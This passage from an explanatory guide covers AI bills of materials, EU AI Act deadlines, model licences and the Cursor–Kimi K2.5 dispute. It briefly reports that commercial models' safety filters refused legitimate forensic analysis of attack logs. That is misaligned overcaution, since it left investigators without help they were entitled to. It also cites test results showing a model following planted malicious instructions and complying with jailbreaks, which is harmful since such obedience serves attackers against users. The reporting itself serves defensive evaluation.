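| Chat template | Hash, and the name of the programmer who read it | The base model's folder | Nothing important |
| Support tickets | A hash for each monthly batch | The support desk and the labelling firm | Whether every label is right |
| Embedding model | Repository identifier and hashes | Hugging Face | Licences of some training datasets |
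| Rented model | Dated snapshot name | The AI company's API | Its weights, its training data and the provider's filters |
| Prompts, tools and settings | Version 12, with one hash | The support team, after a colleague's approval | Nothing important |
| Help pages | Date of the search index | The support team | Whether every page is correct |
| Loading software | Exact version number | The public Python package site | Flaws that nobody has reported |

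The list should also record which component came from which. If someone reports a backdoor in the base model, a search for its name should also find version 9, which has a different name and hash. The list shouldn't contain API keys, but it can name the service that each key unlocks and the person responsible for it.

The last column comes from a complaint by the American officials whom Hamer and colleagues brought together. They wanted a standard way for suppliers to mark missing information, since an empty field could mean either "none" or "we didn't look". They also said different tools produced different lists for the same software. One official found a good list useful because it let staff examine only the components that had changed in a new version.

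The two main formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, were first used to list ordinary software components. CycloneDX comes from OWASP and is also an Ecma International standard. OWASP published the first edition of its *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* in March 2026. SPDX is a Linux Foundation project.

| | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A component with a built-in model card for uses, limits and test results | An AI profile for the type of model, its uses, limits and energy consumption |
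| Datasets | Separate components that the model's card can point to | A Dataset profile for type, size, collection method, access and preparation |
| Prompts | No component type of their own in version 1.6, so an ordinary file with a hash | No class of their own in version 3.0, so an ordinary file with a hash |

SPDX suits the retailer's tickets slightly better because it has standard fields for describing how data was collected and cleaned. Either format can record the hash of version 12 of the prompt, but a program reading the list can't identify the file as one that steers a model unless the retailer adds a note. Newer versions may improve this, though CycloneDX 1.7 mainly added details about cryptography, intellectual property and distribution, according to OWASP. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes updated AI and Dataset profiles, but that version was still a release candidate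 in February.

In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its G7 partners published voluntary guidance on the minimum contents of an AI-BOM. TechInformed reports that the entries fall into seven groups: the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. That month, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) urged policymakers to encourage suppliers to provide such lists and buyers to ask for them. A small retailer probably can't make a large AI company provide one, but it can write its own and leave blank any entries it can't fill in.

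### Models the retailer rents

The row for the rented model has the largest gaps. The retailer can't scan the model's files, read its template, load it without a network or compute its hash. The retailer can ask for contract terms that cover some of the same concerns, including notice before the provider retires a snapshot, quick reports of breaches, and limits on what the provider does with customers' messages. Most small customers have to accept standard terms, so their main way to get good terms is to choose a provider that already offers them.

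A supplier's promises about its working methods are weak evidence that a particular product is secure. In discussing a form on which software companies declare that they follow secure practices, US officials told Hamer and colleagues that a clean kitchen can still produce dangerous food. The retailer should therefore keep running its own release tests on a fixed snapshot of the model.

Government testers can sometimes find out more. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for security weaknesses and dangerous abilities. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models found that agents built on the most secure one it tested were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks as agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, that model complied with 94% of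 plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The DeepSeek results would help a company choose a model for an agent that reads strangers' emails. They are less useful for choosing a model for a support assistant that can only look up orders, and they don't show whether the model knows the returns deadline. A published test also covers the version the testers had, and customers of a closed model can't confirm they are getting the same one.

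Rented models can also block legitimate security work, as happened during the July breach. Hugging Face's investigators first sent the attackers' logs to leading commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A business that may need a model in an emergency should review one beforehand.

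### Legal duties and dates

The European Union's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| Date | Duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Since 2 August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content and give documentation to companies that build on the models |
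| Since 2 August 2026 | Companies offering chatbots make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious |
| From 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| From 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices |

The retailer can ask the company it rents a model from for the documentation in the first row. It may not be able to demand the same for its downloaded model, because the Act exempts most developers who release models under free and open-source licences from having to provide it. Those developers must still publish the training summary.

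A support assistant that answers questions about kettles and late parcels isn't a high-risk use, but adapting the retailer's sorting model to rank job applicants would be. The retailer would then need technical documentation that describes any third-party model it built on, where the training data came from, and how it protects the system against poisoning. The review and the AI-BOM already contain much of this information, so a company planning such a use has a reason to start its records well before December 2027.

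The G7 list doesn't add to these duties, though Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, thinks following it could help companies meet some of them. In the US, officials told Hamer and colleagues in July 2025 that suppliers still treated component lists for ordinary software as voluntary. Without a direct requirement from the White House, agencies had to negotiate for these lists contract by contract.

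## What does a model's licence allow its users to do?

The retailer's AI-BOM lists the source and hashes of the model it downloaded. It should also name the model's licence, which is the permission a publisher gives others to use a work, usually with conditions. Anyone can download weights from Hugging Face, but the publisher might not allow a business to use them.

Publishers often call such models "open", but the term has no single accepted definition, according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026). In the traditional sense, an open-source model comes with the materials needed to study and rebuild it, not just downloadable weights, and with the freedom to use and share it. In June 2026 the G7's digital ministers rejected a simple division into open and closed, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. Their framework uses the term "open washing" for advertising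 an Apache 2.0 licence while keeping the weights, training data or training code private.

### Four kinds of licence

| Kind | Examples | Main condition | Effect on the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Gemma 4 and gpt-oss (Apache 2.0), GLM-5 (MIT) | Keep the licence text and notices with any copy | It can use the model in its shop |
| Company licence with a threshold | Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open | Display the model's name or sign a contract above a certain size | Probably nothing extra while it is small |
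| Use restrictions | StarCoder, Llama | Avoid the listed uses | It has to check the list |
| Non-commercial | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | No commercial use | It can't use the model |

Apache 2.0 and MIT began as licences for ordinary software. MIT's main condition is that its copyright and permission notices "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions" of the work. This condition hardly affects the retailer, which runs its sorting model on its own server and gives nobody a copy.

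The Chinese company Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. If a business sells access to models and its corporate group takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before any commercial use. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently show the name "Kimi K3". Neither rule covers internal use, defined as use that gives no outsider the model, its outputs or its capabilities. A company that used K3 only to sort tickets for its staff might qualify as internal use, but one that let K3 write replies to customers would not. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) points out that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and not "open source".

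Meta has a similar $20 million rule for selling access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. But Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* describes a smaller Meta model released under Apache 2.0, without the user threshold and list of banned uses that came with the Llama models. The retailer therefore has to check each model's licence, because a publisher can use different licences for different models.

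Licences with use restrictions typically ban uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making. A shop that uses a model to sort complaints is unlikely to break such a ban, although Llama's terms also include geographic limits. Non-commercial licences allow or forbid a use according to its purpose. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct has a Creative Commons licence that permits only uses "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". A support assistant helps a shop make money, so even a small retailer can't use SOLAR for one.

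### How a condition gets lost

Some conditions apply to everyone who builds on a model, such as those in the licence of MiniMax, another Chinese AI company. The table traces these conditions through an invented chain of publishers to the retailer.

| Step | What the licence requires | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | | MiniMax publishes the weights with the licence |
| Fine-tuned model | Pass on the licence, display "Built with MiniMax AI", and start the new model's name with "MiniMax" | A consultancy calls it "TicketSorter" and labels it Apache 2.0 |
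| Compressed copy | Pass on the licence and a notice file | A volunteer uploads a single GGUF file and repeats the Apache label |
| Retailer's assistant | Display "Built with MiniMax AI" | The retailer sees the Apache label and displays nothing |

The consultancy broke the conditions. The volunteer and the retailer acted in good faith, but that doesn't give them a permission that MiniMax never gave. If the consultancy had named its base model, the retailer could have discovered the problem by tracing the model back to MiniMax's own page.

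Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often projects drop the licence conditions of the models they use. They collected the licences of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, selected the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, and searched GitHub for Python projects that ran them. They checked each project's licence against the model's. By their rules, the project broke the model's licence in 128,568 of 362,424 model-project pairs (35.5%).

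That figure depends heavily on their assumption that licences with use restrictions require every application to include the original terms. Projects that used such a model but had an ordinary permissive licence made up 84.9% of the violations. Without them, the rate falls to about 5%. A European Union set of rules with no special treatment for AI licences gave 3.2%. Code that only names a model, so that each user downloads it from Hugging Face, arguably distributes no part of it. Even so, a developer who copies the project sees a permissive licence and no sign that the model has restrictions.

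The researchers built a tool that suggests compatible licences, and it found one for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. Changing a product's licence can't fix the conflict if the product uses a model licensed only for non-commercial use, so its developer has to choose another model.

Two studies from 2026 by the same team found similar losses of licence restrictions. In the July study, Jewitt and colleagues followed chains from dataset to model to application. Licences with use restrictions were kept in 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model, but in only 4.2% of those from model to application. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder, a code-writing model, and declared a licence, 314 had dropped its restrictions. One project used SOLAR and declared no licence, so a business that copied the project would get no warning from it of any restrictions on the model.

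The February study, by Jewitt and colleagues, looked at permissive licences, which have the simplest conditions. It found that 95.8% of the models labelled with one lacked the licence text. Among applications that used models with both the licence text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice.

Automated licence checks can also miss a condition. Moonshot released its earlier Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with an added requirement that large products display the model's name. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database used by a popular licence scanner, lists this licence as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* and puts it in the "Permissive" category. A company that automatically approves everything in that category would not notice the added requirement.

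### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

That clause caused a public dispute in March 2026. Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within hours, a developer known as Fynn intercepted Cursor's network traffic and found a model name that revealed its origin, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*.

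Kimi K2.5's licence included the added clause. Moonshot AI's K2 version of the clause requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, or 100 million monthly users, to "prominently display" the model's name. Cursor reportedly had annual revenue above $2 billion, or more than $160 million a month, and its editor showed only the name "Composer 2". Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that Moonshot first raised possible licence violations.

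Cursor's Lee Robinson replied that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model went into the base, and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained K2.5 further on code. This extra training helps explain why Composer 2 scored differently from K2.5 on tests, but it's a weak defence against the display rule, which also covers "any derivative works".

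Cursor's stronger defence was its commercial licence through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models (The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026)). Moonshot then confirmed that Cursor had used K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership. A private contract can replace the conditions of a public licence, so Cursor may never have had to display the model's name. The companies don't appear to have published the contract's terms, and VentureBeat still suspected that Cursor hadn't originally met the attribution requirement.

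Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to name Composer 2's base model "a miss" and promised to disclose the base of the next model, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, built on the same version of Kimi. Moonshot's partnership settled the licence complaint, but Cursor's customers had learned about the Kimi base from a stranger on social media.

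### Does copyright protect weights?

Most of these licences assume that the publisher owns a copyright in the weights, but no court appears to have ruled on this. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data at that point" and contains nothing that copyright protects. Training sets the weights automatically, so it is harder to argue that a person wrote them. Copyright protection is much clearer for the loading code and documentation, which are written works.

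Courts have decided related questions. In the Anthropic case, a federal court ruled on training with other people's books, but that doesn't settle who owns the resulting weights. In cases about code written by people, courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licences as copyright conditions. The Court of Milan held that a company had lost such a licence retroactively by breaking its conditions, which made the company's commercial distribution an infringement.

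If courts treat weights like code, a business that drops a required notice could be infringing copyright. If they treat weights as mere data, the licence's conditions might bind only people who accepted them as a contract. Someone who got the model from a third party, as the retailer did in the MiniMax example, might then have no obligations to the publisher.

The retailer would be unwise to rely on this, because it might have to go through a lawsuit to find out whether it is right. Ross Intelligence, a legal-research start-up, closed because of the cost of defending a copyright case, long before the final judgment. Obeying the licence's conditions is usually cheaper, since many of them require only a line of text on a web page.

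Publishers that want permissive terms can now use a licence written for models. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a single licence that covers a model's weights, code, documentation and data. NVIDIA plans to use it for future models in Nemotron and several other model families.

### The terms of a rented model

The retailer's contract with the provider determines what the retailer may do with the large model it rents. Copyright in the weights hardly matters, because the retailer never receives a copy of them.

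Suppose the retailer wants the rented model to label old tickets so it can train its sorting model on those labels. Provider terms often restrict this kind of training. OpenAI, for example, bans customers from using its models to develop competing ones. Downloaded models can have similar limits. Llama's licence prohibits using it to train competing models, but Meta allows developers to train smaller models with Muse Spark Open. The retailer should check the terms before labelling begins, because it can't easily remove the labels' influence from a trained model.

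In the 2025 study, 81.5% of GitHub projects that used a commercial model's API had a permissive licence. That licence covers only the project's own code, so anyone who copies the code still needs an account with the model's provider and has to accept its terms.

A provider can also withdraw a model. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* gives 60 days' notice as an example. In that time the retailer would have to choose, test and release a replacement. If the retailer had downloaded the model, it could keep running its own copy.

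The retailer can still lose access to later versions. Alibaba built a large following by releasing its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, but since September 2025 it has offered its most capable new models only through its own API. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Alibaba still promises smaller models for download. Companies can keep using the weights they already have, but to get the best new version they have to pay to use it through the API or switch to another model family.

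### Why a licence matters for security

Suppose a researcher reports a backdoor in the retailer's base model, and the retailer has to replace the model within a day. Someone has already published a repaired version, but under a non-commercial licence. Even if the retailer tests the repaired version and finds it safe, the licence doesn't allow the retailer to use it in its business.

Merging models raises a similar problem. A developer can combine the weights of two fine-tuned models, perhaps to add one model's safer behaviour to the other. The result has to satisfy both licences, which is impossible if one forbids commercial use and the other requires people to share new versions on terms that allow it. The retailer would then have to retrain its model or find another, and meanwhile either keep running the faulty one or switch off the service.

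A rights holder can also force a change at short notice. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got the Books3 dataset withdrawn despite its permissive label. The retailer should therefore review its fallback model's licence before it needs the model.

Nobody should rely on the licence shown on a copied model card, the page that describes a model on Hugging Face. An impostor can copy a permissive licence label, just as the fake Privacy Filter copied OpenAI's description, but has no right to license someone else's work and may have changed the files. The retailer should download the licence file from the original publisher's page and store it with the model, along with the file's hash and the date.

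A hidden base model is a security risk even when its licence terms are met. Before Fynn's discovery, a company using Composer 2 would have listed only that name in its AI-BOM. If someone had reported a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, searching the AI-BOM would not have shown that the company used that model.

A valid licence doesn't mean that a model is safe. Moonshot provides Kimi K3 "as is", with no warranty of any kind, including that it doesn't infringe other people's rights. Users who follow the standard instructions for loading K3 with Hugging Face's Transformers library turn on a setting that runs the publisher's own code.

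### When governments restrict supply

Moonshot's new rule for K3 may make it easier for the US government to restrict the model. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government ban people from merely downloading weights. But a cloud company that signs a contract with Moonshot is clearly doing business with it, so sanctions or rules on transactions with foreign adversaries would apply more easily. A small firm that rents K3 from that cloud company could then lose access even if it had broken no rule.

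The US government is already pressing companies to stop using Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 two House committees published a report on Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere, which had all used Chinese models. The committees warned that removing such models later could take years and cost billions, as with equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Cursor told the committees that it was considering moving away from Chinese models (Reuters, *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*). The Trump administration has also discussed making companies disclose their use of these models, which would discourage their use without banning it.

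China could also restrict the supply of some models through the export controls it drafted in October 2026. The retailer could keep running a Chinese model it had already downloaded, but later versions, including any that fix security faults, could arrive late or not at all.
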